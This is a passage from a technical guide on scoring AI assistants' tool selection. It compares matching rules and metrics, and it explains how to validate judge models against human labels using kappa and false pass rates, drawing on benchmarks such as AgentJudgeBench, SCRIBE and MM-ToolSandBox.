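Coverage rewards calling more tools, so an assistant that called all four of the shop's tools on every request would always get full marks. An assistant can score 1 on precision by being cautious and calling only the tool it is surest of. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

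The set-mismatch score counts a swapped tool twice, once as extra and once as missing. If the testers expect tools A and B, an assistant that calls A and gives up scores 0.5, while one that calls A and then tries C scores 0. The penalty also depends on how many tools the testers expect. With five expected tools, one swap would still leave a score of 0.6. Tasks in AgentJudgeBench have between two and five expected calls, so the same mistake lowers the score much more in some tasks than in others.

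Coverage is useless for requests that need no tool, because Verma and colleagues set it to 1 for these requests whatever the assistant calls. Their set-mismatch score, however, falls to 0 after a single unneeded call.

### Deciding whether order counts

The Task Navigation Efficiency evaluator in Microsoft Foundry offers three ways to match a run with the expected calls. An exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with nothing added. An in-order match requires every expected call in the right order but allows others in between. An any-order match only requires every expected call to appear somewhere. If the testers expect A and then B, the results are:

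| Calls, in order | Exact | In-order | Any-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C, A, B | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B, A | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A, C | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The evaluator also returns precision, recall and F1. If testers add arguments to the expected calls, the result no longer measures tool selection alone. Google Cloud also has an any-order match, which returns 1 or 0. Ragas, a toolkit for testing AI applications, requires a strict order by default and includes the arguments in its score.

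For the question about May's refunds, the assistant can read the policy before or after it looks up the orders, so only the any-order match scores both sequences fairly. Requiring a strict order makes sense when one call needs the output of another, or when the assistant must check something before it acts.

Verma and colleagues score order separately, as the share of positions in the expected sequence where the assistant called the expected tool. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a purchase looks unusual. The expected plan is to check the time of the purchase, then the amount, and then combine the results. A model that checked the amount first scored only 0.33, although the two checks don't depend on each other.

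It is better to fix the order of steps only where it matters. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) builds test tasks from recorded runs in which an assistant reached its goal, and requires one step to come before another only if the second depends on the first.

In-order and any-order matches ignore extra calls, so an assistant can pass even if it makes ten pointless searches. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) checks whether each expected call appears anywhere in the run, then adds a separate efficiency score based on duplicate calls and on how well the run covers the shortest path. With two scores, the developer can distinguish an assistant that missed a tool from one that made unnecessary calls.

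### Valid alternatives that the list leaves out

All these formulas count a valid tool as a mistake if the testers didn't think of it. SCRIBE rejects lists of expected tools for this reason.

The problem is common in large collections of tools. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 7,360 requests, each with one accepted combination of tools. They used language models to look for equivalents and found at least one other valid combination for 75.2% of the requests. Requests had an average of 5.3 valid combinations, including the original. For example, five tools could answer a request for historical events on a given date, but the benchmark accepted only one of them.

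The benchmark tests retrievers, the search programs that narrow down an assistant's tools. Its tools come from many overlapping sources, so a single company's assistant will probably have fewer duplicates. Still, the results show that a list of correct tools can distort a comparison if it leaves out equivalent ones. Under the original lists, two retrievers trained to find tools scored 6.4 and 7.2 percentage points higher than the versions without that training. When Zhu and colleagues also accepted equivalent tools, the differences shrank to 4.5 and 3.8 points. The trained retrievers had probably learned, in part, which of several equivalent tools the benchmark happened to list.

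Human reviewers found the same fault in the set-mismatch score. They checked 120 plans for difficult requests in AgentJudgeBench, one reviewer per plan, and disagreed with the tool selection score on nine. Some of the nine used an equivalent tool with a different name, as with `assess_jurisdictional_limits` and `validate_jurisdictional_limits`. Others included an extra call that the reviewer considered reasonable.

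One remedy is to replace each expected tool with a set of interchangeable ones, as Kamiński and colleagues do for each required step. One of their tasks compares Apple, Microsoft and Google as investments. The recorded run fetched a year of share prices with `download`, but a run that uses `get_price_history` instead also passes. Of the 4,651 steps that require a tool, 15.5% accept two or more, and one accepts twelve. In the shop, a question about the return period could accept either `get_refund_policy` or `search_help_pages`. The testers should also decide whether calling both counts as an extra call.

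Such sets depend on how well the testers know the tools. Kamiński and colleagues checked 67 of their listed alternatives by hand and found that all were equivalent, but did not measure how many valid tools the sets left out. Human reviewers of one model's runs would have passed 230 of the 461 cases that the automatic scoring failed. Missing alternatives explain only some of these. The tests replay recorded results, so a call unlike any in the original run returns an error even if it would have worked on the live system.

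Interchangeable sets are also unsuitable when tools work only in certain combinations. If one tool logs in to a platform and another fetches a file from it, both must belong to the same platform. Testers then need several complete lists of acceptable tools. Zhu and colleagues score a result against every accepted list and keep the best score.

For example, if the manager asks for the average refund in May, the testers might accept `query_orders` alone or `query_orders` with `run_code`. An assistant that calls both tools gets a set-mismatch score of 0 against the first list and 1 against the second, so it receives 1. If the testers had written only the first list, a good run would have scored 0.

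Zhu and colleagues keep the best score for each measure separately, which can give perfect precision and recall to an assistant that matches none of the accepted lists. Suppose the accepted lists are A alone and A, B, C and D together. An assistant that calls A and B has a recall of 1 against the short list and a precision of 1 against the long one. A team that reports both measures should calculate them against the same list.

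The third remedy is to ask a judge model about only the mismatches. Kamiński and colleagues built an optional judge that takes a failed step and the assistant's successful calls, and checks whether another tool achieved the same effect. They tested four models as judges on 4,500 failed steps, and the models changed between 4.9% and 5.7% of the fails to passes. The rate varied more by kind of task than by judge model, from 1.8% in tasks built around tools with similar descriptions to 9.8% in those built around different tools from the same service, which suggests that tools with similar descriptions are not always interchangeable.

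This takes less work than judging every call, and a person can review the few steps where the judge's verdict differs from the list. The team can then add any confirmed alternatives to the list so the same case doesn't need judging again. But this kind of judge can only raise scores. It isn't run on steps that passed, so it can't correct a list that accepts an unsuitable tool.

### Combining verdicts when there is no list

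Without a list, a judge can give a verdict on each call, as in the Strands evaluator, but the developer still needs a rule for combining the verdicts.

The most obvious score is the share of suitable calls. The rubric in *MCP-Bench* (2025) converts the share of calls that used the best tool into a score out of 10, so 16 out of 20 earns an 8. An earlier version of Microsoft's tool call evaluator returned a true-or-false verdict for each call and a score for the run, with a pass mark of 0.8. If a team applies that pass mark to the share of suitable calls, one unsuitable call fails a run of four, which scores 0.75, but not a run of five, which scores 0.8.

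Under a stricter rule, a run passes only if every call was suitable, so long runs fail much more often than short ones. If each call has a 95% chance of being suitable, independently of the others, a run of four calls has an 81% chance of passing and a run of twenty has a 36% chance.

SCRIBE's rule, which passes a run if at least one tool was suitable, has the opposite effect. An assistant that chose well only half the time would pass 94% of its four-call runs. The rule suits assistants that make one or two calls per question, but it isn't very informative for longer runs.

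The developer also has to decide how to average across runs. Suppose an assistant makes one suitable call in each of nine short runs, then makes 20 calls in a long run, of which 10 are suitable. The ten runs' scores average 95%, but only 66% of all the calls were suitable. The first figure describes a typical request, while the second gives more weight to requests that took more calls.

*Agent Seer* takes another approach and averages several scores for the whole set of calls. It presents a system from Apple that writes test scenarios from tool descriptions, including the calls an assistant should make. A judge model then scores the tool selection in each scenario from 0 to 10 on three questions:

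- Correctness: do the tools match the user's task?
- Specificity: when there were alternatives, did the most specific tool get the job?
- Completeness: do the calls include every tool the request needs?

The selection score is the mean of the three, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judge also looks for redundant calls, but these don't affect the overall score.

Specificity applies a form of the best-tool standard, while correctness is closer to the capable standard. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean that the assistant used too general a tool or left a tool out. A developer needs the three separate scores to tell which. The mean can also hide a complete failure on one question, since scores of 10, 10 and 0 still give 0.67.

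The same problem arises when several scores are combined into one. *Agent Seer* combines tool selection with scores for whether a tool was necessary, the order of the calls, and the arguments. The overall result was 0.911 using the mean of the four scores, 0.851 using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, and 0.781 using only the lowest score. The judge's verdicts were identical in all three cases, and the ranking of the seven sets of tools barely changed.

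### One run under every rule

Suppose the manager asks, "What was the average refund in May, and which help article explains how long refunds take?" The developer has told the assistant to do all its sums with `run_code`. The assistant makes four calls:

1. `get_refund_policy`, which contains neither refund amounts nor help articles
2. `query_orders`, for May's refunds
3. `run_code`, to calculate the average
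4. `search_help_pages`, to find the article

The first call is a mistake, but the assistant recovers and gets everything it needs. The expected sequence is the last three calls.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall (coverage) | 1 |
| Precision | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.86 |
| Set mismatch | 0.67 |
| Position by position | 0 |
| Exact match | Fail |
| In-order match | Pass |
| Any-order match | Pass |
| Share of suitable calls | 0.75 |
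| Every call suitable | Fail |
| At least one suitable call | Pass |
| Mean of sub-scores, as in *Agent Seer* | 0.9, if the judge gives 7, 10 and 10 |

Recall, the two lenient matches and the at-least-one rule don't count the wrong call, so they give the run full marks. Precision and set mismatch both penalise the one extra tool, but precision divides by the four tools the assistant called, while set mismatch divides by the three expected tools. The mean in the last row stays high because the mistake affects only one of the three sub-scores.

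The position-by-position score is 0 because the useless first call pushed every other call back one place. The same call at the end would have given a score of 1. Position-by-position scoring is therefore a poor measure for any assistant that is allowed to explore.

Reporting both precision and recall is more informative than choosing a single rule. For an assistant that called four tools, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.75 mean that it called every necessary tool and one unnecessary one. A team that needs a single pass or fail could require full recall and limit the number of unnecessary calls.

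### Calls the assistant never made

Now suppose the assistant calls only `query_orders` and `run_code` and skips the help article. The run still gets a perfect score for the share of suitable calls, and it passes the rules that require every call, or at least one, to be suitable, because both calls are suitable and none of these scoring rules can count a missing call.

Recall falls to 0.67 because the assistant missed one of three expected tools. The completeness question in *Agent Seer* covers missing calls without needing a list of expected tools, but it counts for only a third of the selection score. Even if the judge gave 0 for completeness, this run would still score 0.67.

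A check of the final result may not catch a missing call either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on τ² in which a user wanted to return two orders. The assistant transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the test compared the database with the expected state, and both were unchanged.

A judge can catch missing calls without a list of tools by first writing down what the request requires: here, May's refund amounts, their average and the name of an article. The judge then checks whether the assistant called a suitable tool for each item. The share of items with a suitable call works like recall, but it doesn't penalise an assistant for using an unexpected tool. A judge can still overlook a gap. In AgentJudgeBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave full marks for sequence to a plan that lacked the last of three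 expected steps.

The team should write the requirements once for each request and use them for every version of the assistant. LiveMCPBench, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, has a language model write new criteria each time it scores a task. In 23 repeats with the same assistant and 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The assistant's behaviour also varied between repeats, so the new criteria account for only part of this range.

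### Mistakes that lead to further calls

A wrong call can make the next one look sensible. Suppose the manager asks only for May's average refund, and the assistant again starts with `get_refund_policy`. This time, the policy mentions "refund figures" in the help pages. These figures are the maximum refund for each product, so the assistant searches the help pages, finds no average, and then calls `query_orders` and `run_code`.

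Searching the help pages was reasonable given what the assistant had just read, but useless for the manager's request. A judge that considers only the request will reject the first two calls and score the run 0.5, while one that also considers what the assistant knew at the time may reject only the first and score it 0.75.

The number of wasted calls shows how much time and money the assistant lost, while the number of original mistakes shows how many faults the developer has to fix. The judge can record both by marking a wasted call "follows from an earlier mistake" where that applies, instead of simply passing or failing it.

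Some calls made to recover from a failed call are hard to classify even with the full record. Kamiński and colleagues examined 200 calls that appeared in successful runs but that the tasks did not require. They judged 188 redundant or irrelevant and could not decide about the other 12, which were mostly recovery attempts. A rubric should therefore allow an "unclear" verdict, and evaluators should report how often the judge uses it.

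Scoring recovery separately also helps. Vaghasiya and colleagues' Tool-Veritas benchmark gives an assistant a limited chance to correct a failed call, and records whether it succeeded at the first attempt or only after a correction. A team could do the same for tool selection. Suppose one assistant starts with a suitable tool in 90% of runs and never recovers from a bad start, while another starts well in 60% and recovers in a further 30%. Both eventually find a suitable tool in 90% of runs, but the first needs to learn to change course, whereas clearer tool descriptions might improve the second.

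An assistant should not earn credit for recovering when its first mistake did lasting harm. If the shop's assistant had begun by issuing a refund that nobody requested and then made three suitable calls, its share of suitable calls would still be 0.75. Kamiński and colleagues avoid this by listing actions that must not happen in a task, such as deleting a record, and failing the whole run if one occurs. The shop's developer could do the same for any refund the manager did not ask for.

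## Checking the judge against people and known answers

Every formula in the previous section depends on the judge's verdicts being correct. If a judge model wrongly approves searching the help pages for a refund total, the assistant's score goes up, and changing the formula won't correct the error. A developer should therefore test the judge before relying on its scores, by comparing its verdicts with people's or with answers the testers fixed in advance.

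### A sample with enough bad choices

Most assistants choose suitable tools most of the time, so a judge that passed every call in a random sample would nearly always agree with people. The team therefore needs a sample with far more bad choices than ordinary use would produce. A sensible aim is for bad choices to make up at least a third of the sample.

To collect bad tool choices, the team can run the same requests through a weaker model, remove the right tool from the list, or replace a good call with an unsuitable one. Replaced calls are quick to make but tend to be more obviously wrong than real mistakes, so the sample should contain both. Fawzi and colleagues took 20 responses from each of three models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained with their method. Verma and colleagues chose plans for the human study in AgentJudgeBench so that 14 of every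 20 had lost marks on at least one measure. The team should not take bad choices only from calls the judge has already failed, because that sample can't include any that the judge wrongly passed.

Two people then label every call separately, using the judge's rubric and the same information the judge receives. They see the final answer only if the judge does. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict or any other score. In AgentJudgeBench, reviewers saw the scores they were checking and only had to agree or disagree, which may have made them agree more often.

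The team should measure how much the two people agree before they discuss anything, which shows how clear the rubric is. The two then settle their differences, and a third person decides any that remain. If a dispute comes from the rubric, as it would with the syllabus call in SCRIBE, the team should fix the wording and relabel the affected calls. It should also set aside part of the sample until the end, because a judge whose prompt has been rewritten until its verdicts match 100 labels may still do worse on the next 100.

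### Working out kappa by hand

Suppose the shop's team labels 120 calls and rejects 40 of them. The judge gives these invented verdicts:

| | People pass | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| **Judge fails** | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| **Total** | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The judge agrees with the people on 74 + 30 = 104 calls, or 86.7%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. The people passed 80 of the 120 calls and the judge passed 84. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a call with probability 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.467, and both would reject it with probability 0.333 × 0.3 = 0.1. Chance agreement is therefore 0.567, and

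kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.867 − 0.567) / (1 − 0.567) = 0.69

This judge passed 10 of the 40 bad choices, a false pass rate of 25% (95% interval 14% to 40%), even though its kappa was above 0.6, a level researchers often call "substantial". It wrongly failed only 6 of the 80 good choices, or 7.5%.

Kappa becomes unstable when the sample contains few failures. Suppose the team had labelled 100 calls at random and rejected only four. In each row below, the judge also wrongly fails one good call.

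| Bad choices caught | Agreement | Kappa | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 99% | 0.88 | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 98% | 0.74 | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 97% | 0.56 | 50% |
| 1 of 4 | 96% | 0.32 | 75% |

Changing a single verdict moves kappa by 0.14 to 0.24. The false pass rate is no more reliable in this sample, because it is based on only four bad tool choices. Even if a judge caught all four, its true false pass rate could be as high as 53% (the one-sided 95% limit). The limit would be 7% if it caught 40 out of 40, and 3% if it caught 100 out of 100.

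Kappa also depends on how common bad choices are. If the judge in the first example made errors at the same rates on everyday calls, of which 4% were bad, its kappa would fall from 0.69 to 0.39. Kappas are not comparable between samples with different shares of bad choices, so the 0.92 for AgentEval's judge doesn't prove that it is better than SCRIBE's.

In 1,000 calls with the everyday mixture of good and bad choices, this judge would fail 102, and a developer who reviewed those would find that 72 were good choices. The judge would also pass 10 of the 40 bad choices.

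### SCRIBE's 60 instances

Fawzi and colleagues compared their judge with the two researchers who had labelled 60 instances. They ran GPT-4.1 five times, and the table gives the average kappa for the four criteria they report.

| Criterion | Judge and people | The two people |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relevance | 0.861 | 0.755 |
| Correctness | 0.814 | 0.843 |
| Tool relevance | 0.775 ± 0.039 | 0.843 |

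The judge did worst on tool relevance, the only criterion where its kappa varied between runs. The two people agreed well on this criterion, so it wasn't unusually hard for people to apply.

However, the gap between 0.775 and 0.843 amounts to about two verdicts at most in a sample of 60. The ± 0.039 covers only the variation between the judge's runs, not the larger uncertainty from having so few instances. If a third of the 60 were bad choices, the 95% interval for the judge's kappa would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.95.

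Kappa also doesn't show which way the judge erred. Suppose 20 of the 60 instances were bad choices. A judge that passed six of them and made no other mistake would have a kappa of 0.76 and a false pass rate of 30%. A judge that caught all 20 but failed six good choices would have a kappa of 0.79 and a false pass rate of zero. SCRIBE's 0.775 is about equally close to both values. As a filter for SCRIBE's training examples, the first judge would have let bad tool choices through, while the second would only have discarded some good examples.

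### A hundred runs from MM-ToolSandBox

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out both kinds of error. Its benchmark tests assistants that must act on pictures and can choose from 511 tools. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passes a run only if the assistant completed the task, followed instructions, used tools validly, caused no side effects and reported accurate information.

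Three experts separately labelled the same 100 runs, and the majority decided each label. On average, each pair of experts agreed with a kappa of 0.782. The tasks are hard enough that the best model completes fewer than half, so the sample contained plenty of failures. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Experts pass | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 32 | 2 | 34 |
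| **Judge fails** | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| **Total** | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Agreement is 86%, chance agreement is 0.44 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.66 = 51.9%, and kappa is 0.709. This kappa is close to that of the invented judge for the shop, but this judge errs in the opposite direction, by being too strict. It passed only 2 of the 56 bad runs (3.6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 12%) and failed 12 of the 44 good runs (27%). A developer who mainly wants to avoid overrating an assistant would prefer this judge, although it makes assistants look worse than they are.

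A second judge in the study checked whether the simulated user had behaved coherently. It agreed with the experts on 77% of runs, but its kappa was lower than the first judge's because simulated users rarely failed.

Ma, Feng and colleagues chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet as their judge over GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash because it agreed most closely with the experts and had the lowest false pass rate. This is a good way to choose a judge, but the best of three results is partly luck, so a team that does the same should test the winner again on calls that weren't used to choose it.

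The 3.6% applies to whole runs, so it shows little about tool selection. 53% of Claude 4.5 Opus's failures came from a factual error, usually from misreading a picture, in an otherwise sound sequence of steps. A judge could be good at noticing such errors and still miss an inappropriate tool.

### AgentJudgeBench's test against calculated scores

People can label only a limited number of calls. In August 2026, Verma and colleagues published a much larger test, in which a program calculates the correct scores from a list of expected calls.

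AgentJudgeBench contains 3,808 synthetic requests from 15 business fields, such as IT support and energy supply. Each comes with 8 to 19 tools. Every request has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with increasingly vague wording but the same expected tool calls. Five models, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, proposed calls. Six judges then scored the proposals, once with the expected calls in the prompt and once without, producing 321,648 pairs of judgments.

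The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four measures: tool selection, argument names, order and coverage of the request. The program scored the same measures, using the set-mismatch formula for tool selection. Alignment, the study's measure of agreement, is

alignment = 100 × (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

averaged over the requests. If the assistant calls the three expected tools and one extra, the program gives 0.67 for tool selection. A judge that gives 1 has an alignment of 67% on that request, and one that gives 0.5 has 83%. No judge can reach 100%, because 0.67 is not among its options.

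For tool selection alone, averaged over the five models and all levels of difficulty, the results were:

| Judge | With expected calls | Without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 82.1% | +6.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.5% | 82.0% | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 83.2% | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 84.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.6% | 82.9% | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.7% | 81.7% | −11.0 |

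Most teams have to work without the expected calls. In that setting, the six judges score within three points of each other, so a developer would gain little by paying for the largest one. The choice of judge matters much more when the expected calls are included, and the smallest judge does far worse with them than without them.

Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade text, scored 67.5% on tool selection, lower than the six general-purpose judges scored when they weren't shown the expected calls. Training a model to grade prose apparently doesn't prepare it to grade tool calls.

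### Hard requests and a lenient default

In Verma and colleagues' best-known result, all six judges score 77–82% on hard requests when they don't see the expected calls. Each score is an average of the four measures, so it does not describe tool selection specifically. It also hides large differences between the models whose calls the judges scored, with individual results ranging from 69.0% for calls by SmolLM3-3B to 84.6% for calls by Llama-3.3-70B.

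The researchers attribute the band mainly to the difficulty of the requests, but the way they measured alignment offers another explanation. A judge that gave 1 to everything would have an alignment equal to the average score of the calls themselves. The study reports those averages, so the comparison is easy to make for the hard requests:

| Model that proposed the calls | Alignment of a judge that always gives 1 | Alignment of the six judges |
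|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

The comparison is approximate because the averages may weight the types of request differently, which can shift a figure by up to 1.5 points. Still, on calls by Llama-3.3-70B, the judges did about as well as a judge that approved everything. They were more useful on calls by GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B. Alignment, unlike kappa, isn't corrected for chance, so 84% alignment can make a judge seem much better than it is.

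The judges' prompt encouraged this leniency by instructing them that scores "MUST default to 1.0 unless a clear structural violation exists". For tool selection, they had to accept any tool that plausibly helped, which is the capable standard. The program, however, deducted marks for every extra or missing tool. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the judges and the program using different standards.

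A prompt with a default of 0.5 raised average alignment on hard requests by only 0.4 to 1.0 points for the three models with the most capable output, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B. A lenient default is most harmful when the assistant makes many mistakes, which is when a developer most needs the judge to detect them.

Agreement among the judges did not show that their scores were correct. When the judges weren't given the expected calls, pairs of them gave identical scores 92.6% of the time, largely because they all tended to give a score of 1. Combining all six judges did no better than using the best one alone. So if a team replaces its human labels with a panel of models, the models could agree almost unanimously while making the same mistakes.

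The hard requests may also be part of the problem. Three models checked a sample of 198 requests to see whether the rewritten versions still called for the same tools. All three confirmed this for only 76.8% of the hard versions, and GPT-5.4 marked more than a fifth as doubtful. When a rewritten request is too vague to imply the expected tools, a judge that accepts other tools may be right and the program wrong.

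### When showing the expected calls makes a judge worse

Showing the judges the expected calls lowered their alignment, averaged over the four measures, by 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Most of the fall for Gemini was in its scores for order, where alignment dropped from 80.4% to 64.2%. Its alignment on tool selection hardly changed.

In one example, a user asked whether a cloud computing bill would exceed the budget. The assistant's first call needed a predicted trend that no earlier step had produced. Gemini flagged this problem when it judged the plan without access to the expected calls. When it was given the expected calls, it gave the plan full marks for order, with the explanation that the two calls were independent.

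To find out why, the researchers gave two judges a list of expected calls from a different request. On hard requests answered by Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the wrong list or the right one, and 84.6% with no list. QwQ-32B's alignment with the wrong list was within 0.2 points of its result with no list, so it seems to have ignored the wrong list.

The presence of a list probably changed how strictly Gemini judged. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains, but that probably goes too far. If Gemini had matched the calls against the wrong list, it would have found hardly any of the tools there and failed nearly every call, and its alignment would have collapsed. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the study's main results put Gemini's alignment with the right list at 82.2%, not 78.9%.

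A team can run the same control on its own judge by swapping in the expected tools from another request. If the verdicts barely change, the judge isn't using the list of expected tools, and the team should leave the list out. For tool selection, a script can compare the chosen and expected tool names with less compute anyway.

### Rubric format, reasoning and temperature

The researchers tested three other settings, again using the average of the four measures.

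A structured prompt defines each measure and gives rules for scoring it. In the first test, where Qwen3-32B judged calls by Llama-3.3-70B with the expected calls in the prompt, it did 4.8 to 6.5 points better than a short request for an overall assessment. In a second test, where QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, it did 3.9 points better on easy requests and 2.4 better on medium ones, but 0.8 worse on hard ones. A structured prompt is a reasonable default, but each team needs to try it on its own labelled calls.

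Letting QwQ-32B reason before answering changed alignment by at most 0.3 points in any of 24 comparisons. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed alignment by at most 0.6 points. The verdict on a particular call could still differ between a low and a high temperature, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

The rule for converting scores to pass or fail had a larger effect. GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5 in 26.5% of its verdicts. Turning each 0.5 into whichever verdict agreed with the program raised this judge from fifth place of six to first, with an alignment of 97.0%. Such a rule will always favor a judge that often gives 0.5. A team should decide whether 0.5 is a pass or a fail before it sees the human labels.

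### Where people and the program disagree

A calculated score is only a stand-in for human judgement. When Verma and colleagues' reviewers accepted an equivalent tool or an extra call that the program had penalised, a judge that also accepted it would align less with the calculated score, even though it agreed with the reviewers.

Correcting the program's scores can change which judge looks best. For the 120 reviewed plans, the researchers corrected the scores wherever a reviewer had disagreed, then compared the judges again using the average of the four measures. QwQ-32B had led with 82.9% against the original scores, but it fell to 74.3% against the corrected ones, and GPT-OSS-120B led with 79.4%. Each plan had only one reviewer, so some corrections may reflect that reviewer's taste.

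The benchmark leaves out much of what makes tool selection difficult in practice. The models planned every call in advance and never saw a result, so the study can't show whether a judge recognises a call that is premature, repeated or justified by an earlier failure. The tools and requests are also synthetic. Reassuringly, GPT-5.4 did not favour itself on tool selection when it judged its own calls alongside those of other models, although it did overrate the order of its own calls.

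### Judges that follow a wrong reference

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined the influence of references more directly, although it concerned arguments and not the choice of tool. Its judges assessed whether single values in a tool call, such as the ID of a hire car, were correct.

In one test, the researchers took 257 requests and moved the text that revealed the correct value into the output of an earlier call, among seven wrong alternatives. In one version, the judge could see the correct entry. In the other, the prompt cut off the output before that entry but left a wrong alternative visible. With the correct entry visible, the four judges scored a correct value above a wrong one between 91.9% and 99.9% of the time, where 50% is chance. With it cut off, they did so between 39.8% and 49.0% of the time, which is below chance because they tended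 to prefer the wrong value they could see.

The researchers then gave the judges a written note that named the correct value, and changed that value to a wrong one. On two of the three benchmarks, the judges accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points.

A list of expected tools might mislead a judge in the same way if it contains a mistake or leaves out a valid alternative. This is a guess, since the study didn't test tool selection. The study also tested only two specialised scoring models and two open language models of up to 27 billion parameters as judges, and a larger general-purpose model might be misled less often by a bad reference.

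The study's remedy is easier to apply to tool choice. A separate model reads the whole history and writes down the expected value before seeing the assistant's value. These notes improved all four judges on all three benchmarks, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. When this model saw the assistant's value first, it named a wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often. A team could have one model write down what information a request needs, without seeing the tool call, and give that note to the judge. People should check a sample of the notes, since a judge may also follow a bad note.

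Reasoning mattered more here than in AgentJudgeBench. When Qwen3.8-27B had the full history but no note, reasoning raised its score from 85.5% to 90.3%. With a note, reasoning lowered it slightly, from 96.0% to 94.7%. Reasoning may help a judge most when the judge has to work out the right answer for itself, as it usually must when assessing a tool choice without a list.

### Shuffling the rubric and repeating the check

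The order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect a judge's scores. To make its scores more stable, *MCP-Bench* averages them over several versions of the judge's prompt, each with the rubric in a different order. A team can similarly run the judge on its labelled sample with the criteria, tool list and worked examples in several orders. If the false pass rate is 5% in one order and 20% in another, the average hides a fault in the prompt that the team should fix.

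The judges in AgentJudgeBench date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since. Some of the judges' weaknesses may no longer apply, but a team can't assume that a newer model has a lower false pass rate on the team's own tools. The team should rerun the labelled sample whenever it changes the judge model, the rubric or the tool descriptions, and compare the old and new verdicts on each call. Suppose the old judge passed 10 of the 40 bad choices and the new one passes 9. The new judge might have caught one of those 10 and changed no other verdict, or it might have caught six that the old one missed and passed five that the old one caught. In the second case, the team should read all 11 calls before it switches.

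## Reading the score beside the quality of the answer

Even a well-tested judge of tool selection evaluates only one step in producing an answer. A developer should read its score next to a score for the answers, because one can rise while the other falls. The pattern of any mismatch usually shows what needs repair.

### Good answers after poor choices in SCRIBE

Fawzi and colleagues tested their models on 192 questions, including the 75 that students had written. One of the models was ToolACE-8B, a small model specialised in calling tools, which they trained further on their own examples. They ran it with the usual tools, and again with a web search tool that it had never seen in training. The judge passed these shares of the runs:

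| Model and tools | Tool relevance | Answer relevance | Actionability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SCRIBE training | 67.7% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 82.8% |
| After SCRIBE training, with web search | 74.0% | 83.3% | 72.4% | 76.6% |
| Original model | 64.1% | 83.3% | 70.8% | 81.8% |
| Original model, with web search | 64.6% | 81.3% | 73.4% | 76.0% |

These totals don't show how the verdicts combined in each run, but subtraction gives the minimum number of runs that passed an answer check despite an unsuitable tool. In the first row, 62 runs failed tool relevance and only 16 failed answer relevance. Even if all 16 were among the 62, the other 46 had a relevant answer and an unsuitable tool. By the same reasoning, at least 29 runs passed correctness despite an unsuitable tool.

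The judge's mistakes may explain some of these runs, but a more likely explanation for most of them is the student's feedback report, which was included in every prompt. The assistant could answer from the report no matter which tool it had called, and an answer that accurately repeats the report also passes on correctness.

With web search available, the trained model passed tool relevance in 12 more runs but gave 16 fewer relevant answers and 12 fewer correct ones. Fawzi and colleagues write that both models' performance dropped slightly "across metrics", but in their table tool relevance rose for both models, and the original model's actionability rose too.

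The trained model's tool relevance score rose by 6.3 points, but this could be chance, since the standard error of the rise is about 4.7 points if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. If the rise is real, the reason may be that the new tool, web search, is easy to approve. A web search could supply almost any information, so it passes a lenient rubric on most questions, even where the course's own materials would have led to a better answer.

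The researchers also had GPT-4o write 27 questions that should prompt a web search. The trained model called the search tool only nine times, yet 21 of the 27 runs passed tool relevance, so at least 12 passed without a search. A developer who read only that score would not notice that the model usually did not call its new tool.

Tool choice and answer quality also diverged when the researchers varied the size of the small set of added weights they trained. Of the four sizes they tried, they used the largest because it scored best on actionability and correctness in both 8-billion-parameter models, although the smallest scored best on tool relevance.

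Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model without SCRIBE training, chose tools better than the small trained models. Their odds of passing tool relevance were about half those of Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.4 times as high on a course that the training examples had not covered. But 108 students who each talked to Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and ToolACE-8B with SCRIBE training rated all three similarly for relevance, usefulness, actionability, coverage and conciseness. When asked for their favourite conversation, 47.2% chose one with GPT-4o, and the rest split evenly between the other two models.

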